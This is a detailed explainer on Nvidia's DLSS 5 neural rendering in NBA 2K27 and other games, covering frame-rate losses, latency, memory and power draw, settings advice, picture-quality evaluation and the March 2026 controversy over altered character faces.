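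Digital Foundry found a loss of only 41% on the RTX 5060, a much slower card. At 1080p, that would be a drop from roughly 73 frames per second to 43. TechSpot's RTX 5060 lost 70% at that resolution because it ran the Low preset and started from the cap of 240. A reader who saw only the percentages might conclude that DLSS 5 suits the RTX 5060 better than the RTX 5090.

The German site ComputerBase tested nearly every RTX 50 card at 1440p and 4K. In *Nvidia DLSS 5 in NBA 2K27 analyisert*, Andermahr says the effect on speed is very large throughout, and that the RTX 5090 is far ahead of the other cards at 4K. TechSpot's render times are consistent with this lead, since the next-fastest card takes 73% longer to complete the pass.

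Engadget's *NVIDIA's DLSS 5 adds subtle details to NBA 2K27* reports a drop from 240 to 150 frames per second on an RTX 5090 at 4K, or an extra 2.5 milliseconds per frame. Taken at face value, this can't be reconciled with the other results. TechSpot couldn't get beyond 85 frames per second with DLSS 5 on, even on the Low preset. Engadget doesn't mention frame generation, but it must have been on, at least in the second run. At 2X, 150 displayed frames would mean 75 rendered ones, in line with TechSpot's 76.

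### Slow menus and replays on a laptop

Tom's Guide's *I tested DLSS 5 in NBA 2K27 on a mid-range gaming laptop* reports that, on an Asus laptop with an RTX 5070 Ti, DLSS 5 seemed not to lower the frame rate during play but made the menus very slow.

| Part of the game | Frame rate, off | Frame rate, on | Delay, off | Delay, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menu | 109.8 fps | 30.4 fps | 36 ms | 102 ms |
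| Match | 115.8 fps | 115.2 fps | 80 ms | 111 ms |
| Replay | 92.6 fps | 26.9 fps | 57 ms | 129 ms |

During the match, 6X frame generation added frames between the rendered ones. Tom's Guide explains that developers usually switch frame generation off in menus and replays, so the player sees only rendered frames there. By calculation, DLSS 5 adds 24 milliseconds to each frame in the menu and 26 in the replay. A menu with one player in it is easy for the engine to render, but it has as many pixels as a full arena.

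The match results also look equal because something other than the graphics card, probably a frame rate limit tied to the screen, held both runs just under 120 frames per second. The card was only 41% busy without DLSS 5 and 86% busy with it, so the match frame rate is the least informative number in the table for measuring DLSS 5's effect on performance. If 6X was active throughout, the engine rendered only about 19 frames per second, which would also explain the long delay.

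Averages can also hide brief stutters. On Notebookcheck's RTX 5090 laptop at 1440p, 99% of frames took less than 10.1 milliseconds without DLSS 5 and less than 21.5 with it. That difference of 11.4 milliseconds is close to the average increase, so the pass takes a similar amount of time in nearly every frame. The very slowest frames were delayed more. The "0.1% low", a frame rate based on the slowest thousandth of frames, fell from 75.9 to 26.4 fps, which means the frame time rose from 13 milliseconds to 38. Notebookcheck noted that one such frame at the wrong moment can spoil a shot, although it noticed little delay in the controls overall.

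### Memory on 8 GB cards

A graphics card keeps the game's textures, meshes and intermediate images in its own memory, and DLSS 5 needs room there too. When that memory is full, the card has to fetch data from the PC's main memory, which is much slower, and the game stutters.

TechSpot had to lower NBA 2K27 to the Low preset on the 8 GB RTX 5060 to clear a memory warning. It used the same preset on the RTX 5050, which also has 8 GB. This is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's statement that virtually all RTX 50 owners can play at 1080p with the highest preset and DLSS 5. The RTX 5060 may reach the advertised frame rate at that preset, but the warning suggests that it has no spare memory.

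TechSpot tested the 16 GB version of the RTX 5060 Ti. Nvidia also sells an 8 GB version with the same Tensor Core speed, so the pass should take just as long, but its owners may see the same warning as on the RTX 5060.

### Power draw

DLSS 5 also increased the power draw of the fastest cards. Engadget's RTX 5090 typically drew about 400 watts in NBA 2K27 at 4K with DLSS 5 off, and 525 watts with it on. ComputerBase measured a similar rise. Its RTX 5090 drew 144 watts more at 4K, reaching 561, and 201 watts more at 1440p, reaching 500, according to an AI-written brief on the Chinese technology site DoNews.

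The increase was much smaller on slower cards. 3DM's *DLSS5增加显卡功耗* (2026), which also relays ComputerBase's results, lists an increase of about 25% for the RTX 5080 at 4K, about 10% for the RTX 5070 and 5060 Ti, and almost none for the RTX 5060.

Idle time probably explains much of this pattern. At 1440p, an RTX 5090 spends part of each frame waiting for the CPU and draws only about 300 watts. DLSS 5 gives it work to do in that time. An RTX 5060 is already busy and close to its power limit, so extra work slows it down without raising its power draw much. The same reasoning explains why the RTX 5090's increase was larger at 1440p than at 4K.

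A card's power limit can lengthen the DLSS 5 pass. In the Tom's Hardware tests of the leaked version, the Founders Edition reached its limit of 575 watts in Control, while MSI's water-cooled Lightning Z, an RTX 5090 with two power connectors, drew up to 802 watts. In Hogwarts Legacy, both cards ran at just over 120 frames per second without DLSS 5. With it, the Founders Edition fell to 63 and the Lightning Z only to 73. The pass took roughly 7.6 milliseconds on the Founders Edition and 5.6 on the Lightning Z, though both use the same chip. Tests of different RTX 5090 models can therefore give different results even with identical settings.

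The high power draw also raised safety concerns. A member of the HardOCP forum reported that the power connector of an MSI RTX 5090 Gaming Trio OC had melted during a DLSS 5 test in NBA 2K27. According to KOCPC, the card had previously drawn about 450 watts in games and now reached 613.5 watts, slightly above the connector's 600-watt rating. Niederste-Berg (2026), in *Wieder Probleme mit dem 12V-2x6-Stecker*, attributes the damage to the high power draw. KOCPC considers the cause unconfirmed, since such connectors had melted on other cards before DLSS 5 existed. Anyone who tests DLSS 5 on an RTX 5090 should still make sure that the plug is fully inserted and watch the power reading along with the frame rate.

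## How to get a playable frame rate

The first step towards a higher frame rate in NBA 2K27 is to update the game, because the model Nvidia released in October 2026 takes about half as long per frame as the launch version. Players can check whether they have the new model by looking up the DLSSNR file's version in Windows. The new library is version 310.9.16.0, according to Tom's Hardware's *Official DLSS 5 running on unsupported games delivers up to 90% better*.

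The remaining options are lower graphics settings, Super Resolution, a lower output resolution and frame generation. How much each one helps depends on whether it reduces the time spent on the engine's work or the neural rendering pass, or only adds frames.

### Lower settings and Super Resolution

PC players usually respond to a low frame rate by lowering the graphics preset or turning on Super Resolution. These changes reduce the engine's rendering time but not the time taken by the DLSS 5 pass, which runs on the upscaled frame.

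In its launch test, TechSpot ran NBA 2K27 at 4K on an RTX 5090. With DLSS 5 on, the game ran at 76 frames per second at maximum settings, 78 on the High preset and 85 on Low. Turning DLSS 5 off raised the Low result to 240, which appears to be the game's frame rate cap.

Super Resolution did little better. In TechSpot's test of an RTX 5060 Ti at 1440p, switching from DLAA to Quality mode raised the frame rate by 9% with DLSS 5 on, from 46 to 50 frames per second, and by 28% with it off. The switch saved about 1.7 milliseconds per frame in both cases, but that was a smaller share of the frame time with DLSS 5 on, when each frame took nearly 22 milliseconds before the switch. Lower Super Resolution modes brought no further gain.

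Path tracing is also very demanding, but upscaling helps a great deal. The engine traces rays for each pixel it draws, and in Performance mode it draws only a quarter as many. In TechSpot's example, a path-traced game goes from 40 frames per second to more than 60.

Lower settings can raise a game from 40 frames per second to 60 with DLSS 5 on, if the engine takes up enough of the frame time. For example, a path-traced game might need 17.1 milliseconds per frame on an RTX 5090 at 4K, and the launch version of DLSS 5 adds 7.9, which makes 40 frames per second. If Super Resolution cuts the engine's part to 8.8 milliseconds, the game reaches 60. TechSpot concluded that a player who gets 40 at maximum settings can't reach 60 by changing them, which is true of NBA 2K27, where the engine's share is already small, but too strong as a general rule.

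A player can check whether lowering the graphics settings will help much by turning DLSS 5 off. If the game then runs at 150 frames per second, lower settings will save little time per frame, but if it runs at 50, they are still the best place to start.

They have also helped slightly more since October. With the pass taking half as long as it did at launch, the RTX 5060 Ti would go from about 68 frames per second with DLAA to 77 with Super Resolution, a gain of 13%.

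TechSpot reports that some modders have moved the pass to before the upscaling step. At 4K in Performance mode, the model would process a quarter of the pixels in roughly a quarter of the time. But it would also work from a coarser frame that Super Resolution has not yet smoothed, and Super Resolution would enlarge whatever the model added. The official version doesn't offer this order.

### A lower output resolution

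Lowering the output resolution shortens the DLSS 5 pass. With the launch model, TechSpot's RTX 5070 Ti ran at 44 frames per second at 4K, 86 at 1440p and 126 at 1080p.

The drawback is a blurry picture. A monitor has a fixed number of pixels, so each pixel of a 1080p picture on a 1440p screen has to cover one and a third screen pixels in both directions. The monitor or graphics card blends neighbouring pixels to make the picture fit. TechSpot calls this a terrible way to play.

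1080p scales better than 1440p on a 4K monitor because each pixel can fill a block of exactly two by two. Nvidia's driver has an integer scaling option for this, which makes the picture blocky instead of blurred. Running the game in a 1440p window avoids stretching, but the picture is smaller.

Even a sharp 1080p picture has fewer pixels to show what DLSS 5 adds. A shadow under a collar that is two pixels wide at 4K is only one pixel wide at 1080p. Players who bought a 4K monitor for its detail may well prefer to play at 4K with DLSS 5 off.

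### Frame generation and the delay it leaves

Frame generation produces by far the highest frame rates, but the game still responds to input at the pace of the rendered frames, and frame generation adds more delay.

Frame generation causes the delay because it interpolates between frames, as NVIDIA's research on DLSS 4 describes. The card has to hold back a finished frame while it shows the generated ones.

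In Nvidia's 1080p result, for example, the engine rendered 43 of the 258 frames displayed each second (Andreadis, *NVIDIA's DLSS 5 benchmarks show the RTX 5060 hitting 250+ FPS*, 2026). The screen shows a new frame every 3.9 milliseconds, but the engine reads the controls and draws a frame only every 23.3 milliseconds.

If the player presses the shoot button just as the engine starts a frame, the frame that shows the player's arm starting to rise is ready 23.3 milliseconds later. The card first shows five generated frames, which takes another 19.4 milliseconds, so the rendered frame appears about 43 milliseconds after the press, although the generated frames already show part of the movement. In a game that rendered all 258 frames per second, the delay would be 3.9 milliseconds. A press that comes just after the engine has read the controls has to wait up to another 23.3 milliseconds. The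 mouse or controller, the processor and the monitor add their own delays in every case.

The time for which the card holds back a frame depends on both the multiplier and the rendered frame rate:

| Rendered frame rate | Held at 2X | Held at 4X | Held at 6X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 fps | 16.7 ms | 25.0 ms | 27.8 ms |
| 60 fps | 8.3 ms | 12.5 ms | 13.9 ms |
| 90 fps | 5.6 ms | 8.3 ms | 9.3 ms |

A game that renders 60 frames per second at 6X has a shorter hold than one that renders 30 at 2X. It therefore makes sense to reach a playable rendered rate before using frame generation to match a fast monitor's refresh rate. A high multiplier also leaves the game engine less computing time, so players should choose the lowest one that looks smooth.

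Nvidia has also tried to reduce that computing time, and in October it released a beta of a performance mode for frame generation through its app. The mode, called Preset C, is up to 35% faster on an RTX 5060, at some loss of picture quality, according to *Nvidia macht DLSS 5 bald doppelt so schnell* (SecurityDog, 2026). It is unclear from the report whether the 35% refers to the frame-generation step or to the displayed frame rate. The mode doesn't speed up the neural rendering pass.

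### How Nvidia shortened the pass

At the March showing, one RTX 5090 rendered the game and another ran the DLSS 5 model, according to HotHardware. With two cards, the second can process one frame while the first draws the next, so the slower card sets the frame rate. On a single card, the two jobs share one chip, so their times largely add up.

Edward Liu of Nvidia told TweakTown that his team had DLSS 5 running on a single RTX 5090 after two months, and that by September it was more than five times as fast as at the start. Inven Global's *Starting with 'NBA 2K27'... Title Support to Expand* also reports a roughly fivefold gain, and adds that Nvidia promised further model updates for the autumn. GamesBeat's *Nvidia’s DLSS 5 looks compelling in NBA 2K with performance improvements* reports that Liu claimed a sevenfold gain over the same six months.

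Nvidia's October figures support a fivefold gain by September rather than a sevenfold one. Günsch, in *Nvidia DLSS 5*, reports that the company claimed another doubling and a tenfold gain since March. A sevenfold gain by September would have made the total fourteenfold.

If the fivefold gain applies to a 4K frame on an RTX 5090, the March version needed about 40 milliseconds for the pass. A card doing nothing else would have managed only 25 frames per second, which helps explain why Nvidia used two cards. The tenfold figure has since caused some confusion. Słomski wrote in a November headline on War Thunder that DLSS 5 now ran ten times faster, but that gain is measured from the March version, which nobody had played with outside Nvidia's demonstrations. The gain for players since release is about twofold.

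The October model has 118 million parameters, 24% fewer than the September model, which must therefore have had about 155 million. That fits the leaked 158 MB file if each parameter takes one byte, with a few megabytes left for program code.

The smaller network probably explains only part of the gain. If the time fell in proportion to the number of parameters, a pass of 7.9 milliseconds would shrink to 6.0, not to about 4. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia doubles DLSS 5 performance, reduces 4K VRAM usage by 20%* quotes Nvidia as also crediting "systematic pipeline optimizations", which would have had to cut the remaining 6.0 milliseconds by about a third.

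Nvidia also claims 20% lower use of graphics memory at 4K. The missing parameters free only about 37 MB, so most of the saving probably comes from the intermediate results that the network stores while it runs. The saving should help 8 GB cards, which had too little memory for NBA 2K27's higher presets at launch. But Nvidia gives it only as a percentage, so owners of these cards have to raise the preset to find out whether the memory warning disappears.

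The new model reached NBA 2K27 on 16 October for RTX 50 cards and GeForce NOW. Günsch also lists RTX Spark laptops, which went on sale the same day. Nvidia promised that later games would have the improvements from the start, so Hogwarts Legacy and Where Winds Meet should not need a separate update.

### Why half the time doesn't mean twice the frame rate

The update shortens only the pass. The engine takes as long as before:

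gain = (engine time + old pass time) / (engine time + new pass time)

For example, an RTX 5070 that runs a game at 1440p and 120 frames per second without DLSS 5 spends 8.3 milliseconds on each frame. The launch model adds 10.2 milliseconds, for a total of 18.5, which lowers the frame rate to 54. If the October model adds 5.1 milliseconds, each frame takes 13.4 and the game runs at about 74 frames per second. Halving the time DLSS 5 adds would therefore raise the frame rate by only 38%, leaving it 46 frames per second lower than without DLSS 5.

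The gain is smaller in games where the engine takes longer on each frame. In a game that runs at 50 frames per second without DLSS 5, the same card would go from 33 to 40 with it, a rise of 20%. The frame rate could double only if the engine took no time.

### What the October model gains on each card

Nvidia claimed a gain of up to 1.4 times for NBA 2K27. TechSpot retested the game on 21 October and found that the pass had become nearly twice as fast across the RTX 50 series. It said the loss of speed was smaller but still significant.

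The table below uses the frame rates from TechSpot's launch test and calculates the October numbers by assuming that the pass now takes exactly half as long. Those numbers are slightly optimistic, because TechSpot found that the pass was not quite twice as fast.

| Card and resolution | September, measured | October, calculated | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090, 4K | 76 fps | 109 fps | 43% |
| RTX 5080, 4K | 53 fps | 83 fps | 57% |
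| RTX 5070 Ti, 1440p | 86 fps | 129 fps | 50% |
| RTX 5070, 1440p | 67 fps | 102 fps | 52% |
| RTX 5060 Ti 16 GB, 1440p | 50 fps | 77 fps | 54% |
| RTX 5060, 1080p | 73 fps | 112 fps | 53% |
| RTX 5050, 1440p | 33 fps | 55 fps | 66% |

TechSpot similarly found big gains at 1440p on the RTX 5070 Ti and 5070. It called the RTX 5060 Ti and 5060 more playable, though DLSS 5 still slowed them considerably, and said the RTX 5050 became playable at 1080p "with a catch". The RTX 5090 still performed best.

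Most of the calculated gains exceed Nvidia's claim of "up to 1.4", possibly because of frame generation. Nvidia measured its September results at 6X, where the time for each rendered frame also includes generating five others. Halving the pass time in those results gives a gain of about 1.36 on an RTX 5080 at 4K and less on the other cards, which is close to Nvidia's claim. If Nvidia used the same method in October, players who leave frame generation off can expect a larger gain than it advertised.

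Modders who moved the new library into games without official support found it up to 40% faster than the old one, according to Tom's Hardware. Halving the pass time would produce that gain in a game where the pass had taken a little over half of each frame. One user on X reported a gain of up to 90% in The Witcher 3. For a halved pass to produce that, it must have taken about 95% of the frame time before, which is hard to believe for that game. The older run may have had some other problem, such as full graphics memory, so this result is a poor guide to what other players will get.

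DLSS 5 still lowers the frame rate substantially, even with the faster model. Schilling found a massive drop in Where Winds Meet in late November, more than a month after the update.

### When to turn DLSS 5 on

A sensible target for most games is 60 rendered frames per second. The table gives the estimated time for the October pass, which is half of TechSpot's launch time. It also gives the frame rate a game needs without DLSS 5 to stay at 60 with it. The 1080p times are the 1440p times scaled by pixel count.

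| Card | 1080p | 1440p | 4K |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 1.0 ms, 64 fps | 1.8 ms, 67 fps | 4.0 ms, 79 fps |
| RTX 5080 | 1.7 ms, 67 fps | 3.1 ms, 73 fps | 6.9 ms, 102 fps |
| RTX 5070 Ti | 2.2 ms, 69 fps | 3.9 ms, 78 fps | 8.5 ms, 122 fps |
| RTX 5070 | 2.9 ms, 72 fps | 5.1 ms, 86 fps | 11.1 ms, 178 fps |
| RTX 5060 Ti 16 GB | 4.0 ms, 79 fps | 7.1 ms, 104 fps | 15.6 ms, out of reach |
| RTX 5060 | 4.8 ms, 84 fps | 8.5 ms, 122 fps | 18.9 ms, impossible |
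| RTX 5050 | 6.8 ms, 101 fps | 12.0 ms, 214 fps | 26.6 ms, impossible |

To use it, a player should:

1. Turn off DLSS 5, frame generation and any frame rate limiter, and set the game to the monitor's own resolution.
2. Play a demanding scene and note the frame rate.
3. If it is below the number in the table, lower the settings or use a faster Super Resolution mode until it is a few frames above.
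4. Turn on DLSS 5, then add frame generation if the monitor can show more frames.

If the settings needed in step 3 harm the game's appearance more than DLSS 5 improves it, DLSS 5 is better left off.

The RTX 5090 can use DLSS 5 at 4K in most games that already run well at that resolution. The RTX 5080 and 5070 Ti suit 1440p and can use it at 4K only in undemanding games. The RTX 5070 also suits 1440p, while the RTX 5060 Ti and 5060 suit 1080p. These limits largely match Nvidia's recommendations, which were hard to defend with the launch model.

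Laptop owners can get a closer estimate from the row for a slower desktop card. At launch, Notebookcheck's RTX 5090 laptop took about as long to run the DLSS 5 pass as a desktop RTX 5070.

The target frame rate can vary by game. Someone exploring Hogwarts Legacy may be happy with 40 rendered frames per second and 2X frame generation. An RTX 5070 could render those 40 frames at 4K with DLSS 5 on if it renders about 72 with it off. In a competitive War Thunder match, quick response matters more than better lighting. In NBA 2K27, RTX 5050 owners can leave DLSS 5 off during play and press F9 to turn it on for replays and screenshots, where a low frame rate matters less.

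## How to judge the picture

With DLSS 5 on, a close-up in NBA 2K27 can look more like a television broadcast even if a highlight flickers on a player's forehead or a star looks five years older than he really is. Realism, stability and faithfulness are therefore worth judging separately.

A realistic frame looks like a photograph of the scene. A stable picture stays steady while people and the camera move. A faithful picture still shows what the studio made, with the same person, cloth and time of day. A model that gave every character the same handsome face would be realistic and stable but unfaithful. A pass that changed nothing would be perfectly faithful but add no realism.

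### A fair comparison

The two pictures being compared should differ only in the neural rendering pass. 2K has a switch for this pass that is separate from Super Resolution, so a tester can leave every other setting unchanged. A saved replay keeps the players, camera and lights the same. Frame generation should be off at first because generated frames have their own errors.

1. Pause a replay on a close-up and save the frame with the pass on and off, in a lossless format such as PNG.
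2. Look at both at full size on a monitor. DSOGaming warns that the differences may seem minimal on a phone.
3. Run the replay at normal speed and watch one spot, such as a hairline, in each run.
4. Repeat from the camera used in play, then in a scene with different light.
5. Turn on the Super Resolution and frame generation settings normally used, and look again.

Camera distance greatly affects how much detail is visible. If a head is 1,000 pixels tall in a close-up and 50 in the overhead view, a shadow under the nose that is 20 pixels wide in the close-up is one pixel wide in the overhead view.

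| Subject | Possible gain | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | Softer skin shadows, light through the ears | Age, skin colour, shape of the eyes and mouth |
| Hair | A bright rim, more distinct strands | Whether the hairline moves or strands come and go |
| Cloth | Deeper folds, clearer weave | Whether the pattern and team colour stay the same |
| Reflections | More natural brightness | Whether the reflected player still matches the real one |
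| Text | None needed | Whether names, numbers and logos keep their exact shapes |

People without a suitable card can look at Nvidia's published full-screen 4K comparisons of Cade Cunningham, Tyrese Haliburton and the courtside spectators. But Nvidia chose those shots, and none shows the game in motion.

Testers who know that DLSS 5 is on may see an improvement because they expect one. To rule this out, a friend can show the two versions in random order while the tester guesses which is which. Someone who sees no difference has about a 1% chance of getting at least nine out of ten guesses right. In live play, the tester could recognize DLSS 5 by its lower frame rate, so the test needs still frames or two recordings at the same frame rate. The test only shows whether the difference is visible, not which version the tester prefers.

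### Why similarity scores don't settle it

Researchers often grade an upscaler by comparing its output with a reference picture. A common score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR. With brightness running from 0 to 1, the calculation is

error = average of (tested pixel − reference pixel)²

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(1 / error)

A higher score means a closer match to a reference picture. DLSS 5 has no reference picture, and comparing its output with the engine's own frame would measure only how much DLSS 5 changed that frame.

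In the earlier example of a collar's shadow on a neck, the model changed each of the five pixels by 0.10, so the mean squared error is 0.01 and the PSNR is 20 decibels. A faulty model that reversed those changes, drawing a bright stripe under the collar instead of a dark one, would also score 20 decibels. A model that left every pixel unchanged would get the best possible score.

More elaborate scores such as SSIM and LPIPS also need a reference picture. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small areas of the two pictures. LPIPS compares how a neural network responds to them, and it often agrees better with human judgement.

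Another measure, FID, compares the statistics of a large set of generated pictures with those of real photographs. It could help show whether thousands of frames from NBA 2K27 look more like broadcast footage with DLSS 5 on. But the score would barely change if one player had the wrong chin, so FID can't measure faithfulness.

Stability is easier to measure. If a replay is paused and the engine keeps drawing the same view, the picture should barely change:

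flicker = average of |this frame − previous frame|

A clear rise in flicker when the pass is switched on would suggest shimmer. For moving scenes, the tester has to shift the previous frame along the motion vectors before subtracting it from the current one. A blurred picture flickers less, so low flicker is good only if the picture stays sharp.

### What reviewers saw in NBA 2K27

Reviewers largely agreed that DLSS 5 improved close-ups. DSOGaming and Engadget both used an RTX 5090, and both thought the players looked like plastic without DLSS 5. With it on, Engadget saw more skin texture, especially on faces and arms, and slightly more realistic shadows. In replays, DSOGaming found that it fixed both the plastic look and a crowd that had looked flat and dated. Andermahr, who compared videos and screenshots for ComputerBase, concluded that faces improved the most. HotHardware called the effect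 "immediately obvious" in the shot of Cunningham.

Tom's Guide tested an Asus laptop with an RTX 5070 Ti. In captures of Jalen Brunson and Victor Wembanyama, its reviewer noticed fine skin detail and sweat reflecting the arena lights. The stitching on Brunson's jersey and on a couch in a cutscene was also clearer.

That stitching is a good place to check faithfulness. DLSS 5 doesn't sharpen textures, so the stitches may already have been in the game's textures, and the pass may have made them stand out with tiny shadows. If the same patch of cloth has no stitches with the pass off, the model added them.

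The same reviewer had tried the game before launch on an RTX 5090 desktop, an RTX 5060 laptop and GeForce NOW. The resulting Tom's Guide article, *I wanted to hate Nvidia’s DLSS 5 ‘AI filter’*, reports much better facial texture, more defined hair, deeper contrast and an improved crowd. Nvidia ran those demonstrations with frame generation on, so they are less useful for judging how the pass itself behaves in motion.

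The gains are smaller in normal play. Andermahr found the differences rather small there, and Engadget saw no major benefit in the overhead view. DSOGaming, which used two medium-distance cameras and a close one, also thought the improvement was "not that huge".

Reviewers disagree most clearly about how much the crowd visibly improves. DSOGaming thought it looked much better and was the biggest improvement during play. Engadget found the lighting on the distant crowd only a little more nuanced. They may have used different in-game cameras, which would explain much of the disagreement, because a spectator drawn twice as tall gives the model four times as many pixels to work with.

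Faults were rare in the official version. Andermahr found no graphics errors. Tom's Guide saw no fizzing or ghosting around hair, but its reviewer was discussing pairs of screenshots, and fizzing only shows in motion. Andermahr's finding is stronger evidence because he also compared videos.

In March, Digital Foundry noticed that reflections were not always correct, according to Notebookcheck. A later Notebookcheck report on Digital Foundry's launch test concentrates on frame rates and mentions no picture faults, but that isn't enough to conclude that Nvidia has fixed the reflections. Coarse reflections and shadows in the game's own frame also stay coarse, as TechSpot noted of Nvidia's examples.

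An indoor basketball arena is also a fairly easy test, because the lamps stay in place and there are no leaves, rain or smoke to flicker. A clean result there is only weak evidence that DLSS 5 can handle a scene like a forest in a storm.

The game may also flatter DLSS 5 because a weak starting picture leaves more room for improvement. Engadget's reviewer half suspected that 2K had left the character models slightly "undercooked" to help Nvidia, but there is no evidence of that. DSOGaming offers a simpler explanation, that lighting was already one of the biggest problems in recent NBA 2K games. TechSpot also thought Nvidia's "before" shots fell short of the best current graphics, and was more curious about games that already use full path tracing.

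### Why they disagreed about its worth

DSOGaming and Engadget saw much the same thing on the same model of card but came to opposite conclusions. Engadget decided that a subtle improvement wasn't worth the lower frame rate and higher power draw. DSOGaming's reviewer called NBA 2K27 with DLSS 5 the best-looking sports game on any platform and, as a fan of the series, would play it with DLSS 5 on. But he advised players who struggle to hold 40 frames per second to skip DLSS 5.

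Others combined praise with reservations. PC Gamer thought DLSS 5 could look good but found the loss of speed on an RTX 5080 unacceptable. After a few hours of testing for HotHardware, Killian (2026) put "Incredible Photorealism" in the headline of *NVIDIA DLSS 5 Neural Rendering Tested*, but reminded readers that the technology was at an early stage. Andermahr called it a big visual leap in this game and probably the future, but stressed its very high demands.

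Duncan Robertson of GamesRadar+ had feared that DLSS 5 would be a toxic influence on the games industry. After playing with it, he listed photorealistic environments and characters among the things that work, at least "in games like this", in *Hands-on with DLSS 5 in NBA 2K27*. His praise is useful evidence about the picture because he had been sceptical, but he limited it to games that aim to look real.

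Whether DLSS 5 is worth using depends on how someone plays the game, so more screenshots won't settle it. The gain is largest in close-ups, where people who make highlight clips spend a lot of time. People who play ranked matches from the overhead camera mostly see the view where the gain is smallest, yet DLSS 5 adds the same number of milliseconds to each frame.

### The October model

Nvidia claimed that its smaller, faster October model kept comparable picture quality. TechSpot compared it with the September model in NBA 2K27 and concluded that the picture had changed little. For most players, the update therefore affects performance more than appearance.

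TechSpot also asked whether Nvidia had toned the effect down. The effect certainly changed a lot before the release. In early September, TechSpot found the official examples drastically weaker than those from March. DSOGaming thought the effect in NBA 2K27 was weaker than in most mods, and wondered whether Nvidia and 2K wanted to avoid a backlash.

DLSS 5 may look weaker in NBA 2K27 than in the March demonstration largely because of the settings. According to Notebookcheck, Nvidia representatives said the demonstration ran with every intensity slider at maximum, while Visual Concepts chose its own settings for NBA 2K27. Nvidia also changed the model between the demonstration and the game.

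To compare September with October, a tester can use the engine's frame as a baseline and measure how far each model departs from it:

strength = average of |pixel with DLSS 5 on − pixel with it off|

In a hypothetical example, if the September model changed the average pixel in a replay by 0.05 and the October model changed it by 0.04, the effect would be 20% weaker. That result would apply only to that scene. Players can't see whether a studio also changed its own settings in the same update, but the studio's developers can isolate the model's effect by running both models with identical settings.

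A smaller network might brighten a face just as much as a larger one but draw the skin in coarser detail, so the strength of the effect isn't enough to judge the picture by. The loss of detail should be visible up close in pores, eyelashes and the edges of shadows.

### Hogwarts Legacy

Hogwarts Legacy (2023) is a harder test of faithfulness. Its students and teachers are invented, and look less realistic than scanned basketball players. If the model made a witch's face look more like an ordinary photograph, it might also make her look less like the original character.

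The official version appears to avoid this by doing less. Janczak (2026), in *NVIDIA przykręca DLSS 5. Twarze bliższe oryginałowi*, found that Nvidia's October preview was much calmer than the March demonstration and kept faces closer to the original. Creative Bloq's *Nvidia DLSS 5 in Hogwarts Legacy looks surprisingly subtle* described the launch trailer similarly when the update arrived on 5 November. Some viewers struggled to see any worthwhile difference. One joked that the comparison showed "Before vs Before", and another complained that players lost speed for almost nothing.

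Nvidia says it aims to "boost environmental uplift while preserving character identity" in the game. A fair test should therefore include the stone walls, the robes, the candlelit rooms and the trees around the castle, not just faces. Ray tracing should be on, since the model works better from a well-lit frame.

Both judgements are based on compressed footage that Nvidia selected, so a player may see more on a monitor than the trailer shows. The complaint about speed is still reasonable, because a weaker effect probably takes just as long to compute. If the difference is still hard to see at full size, it is better to leave DLSS 5 off.

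### Matching a fault to its cause

A visible fault in a DLSS 5 picture may not come from DLSS 5. Wccftech's *A YouTuber Just Debunked DLSS 5’s Geometric Anomalies* reports that the YouTuber WhizzDumbPlayz checked the original footage of a Bethesda game from the March showing and found that hair already seemed to appear and disappear and shadows already behaved strangely. He suggested that the game's ordinary lighting had failed to shade part of a nostril correctly, and that frame generation had probably caused some of the faults in motion. DLSS 5 may have exaggerated errors that were already in the frame.

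Switching off one feature at a time is the quickest way to find the cause of a visual fault. If the fault disappears when frame generation is off, frame generation is the likely cause. If it remains after the neural rendering pass is off as well, it comes from the game's own frame or from Super Resolution. A fault that appears only with the pass on can still result from a poor input, so it helps to inspect the same spot in the original frame.

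The causes below are the most likely, given how each feature works. For example, Tom's Guide's impressions of the three models suggest that model A increases contrast and model C brightens faces, with model B in between.

| What the player sees | Likely cause | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Double edges around a fast ball or hand | Frame generation | Turn it off and repeat the replay |
| Smears behind moving objects with frame generation off | Poor input: wrong motion vectors | Compare moving and still objects |
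| Blurry textures, blocky reflections, jagged shadows | Poor input frame | Look for the same fault with the pass off |
| Hair that comes and goes | Poor input if also visible with the pass off; otherwise the model | Step through the same frames in both versions |
| Highlights that shimmer on a still face | Model | Pause the replay and compare flicker with the pass on and off |
| Altered letters, or dirt that turns into stubble | Model | Compare the original mark at full size |
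| Deep wrinkles, coarse skin, dark edges around the eyes | Studio settings: too much structure | The studio can lower structure intensity |
| A colour shift across the whole scene | Studio settings: too much tone | The studio can lower tone intensity |
| Faces too bright or contrast too harsh throughout | Studio settings: unsuitable model | The studio can try another of the three models |
| An outline around a character, or a pasted-in look | Studio settings: poor mask | The studio can inspect or soften the mask |
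| Hardly any difference in close-ups | Studio settings: weak effect, or a good original frame | The studio can raise the intensity in the same scene |

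## The dispute over artistic intent

Since Nvidia announced DLSS 5 on 16 March 2026, critics have complained that its images can be sharp, steady and free of visible faults but still not what the artists wanted. Much of the criticism concerned a single face.

### What Nvidia showed in March

NVIDIA published comparisons from Resident Evil Requiem, Starfield, Hogwarts Legacy, the football series EA Sports FC and its own Zorah scene. Journalists at GTC also saw Assassin's Creed Shadows and The Elder Scrolls IV: Oblivion Remastered. All but Zorah were games people could already buy. Capcom's horror game Requiem had come out on 27 February, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Resident Evil Requiem bosses talk leaks, Switch 2, and remakes*, so many viewers already knew what its characters looked like.

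One of those characters is Grace Ashcroft, a young FBI analyst. DLSS 5 gave her plump lips and a button nose and turned the light filtering through her hair into blonde highlights, according to a TheGamer article excerpted in OpenCritic's *Capcom And Ubisoft Developers Were Reportedly Unaware Of Nvidia's Controversial DLSS 5*. Critics called her "yassified", internet slang for a portrait that beauty filters have made glamorous and hard to recognise.

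Grace became the standard example partly because anyone could judge her close-up without technical knowledge, and the side-by-side pictures were easy to joke about. Creative Bloq's *Even major developers were shocked by Nvidia's DLSS 5 announcement* connects the reaction to memes and the beauty standards of AI-generated images.

Capcom had also publicised the work behind her appearance. Gematsu's *Resident Evil Requiem ‘Creators’ Message #1′ developer diary* (2025) reports that the team modelled her hair partly on a custom-made wig and made her face redden while she hangs upside down. DLSS 5 can alter hair colour and skin tone.

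### Praise, ridicule and Huang's two answers

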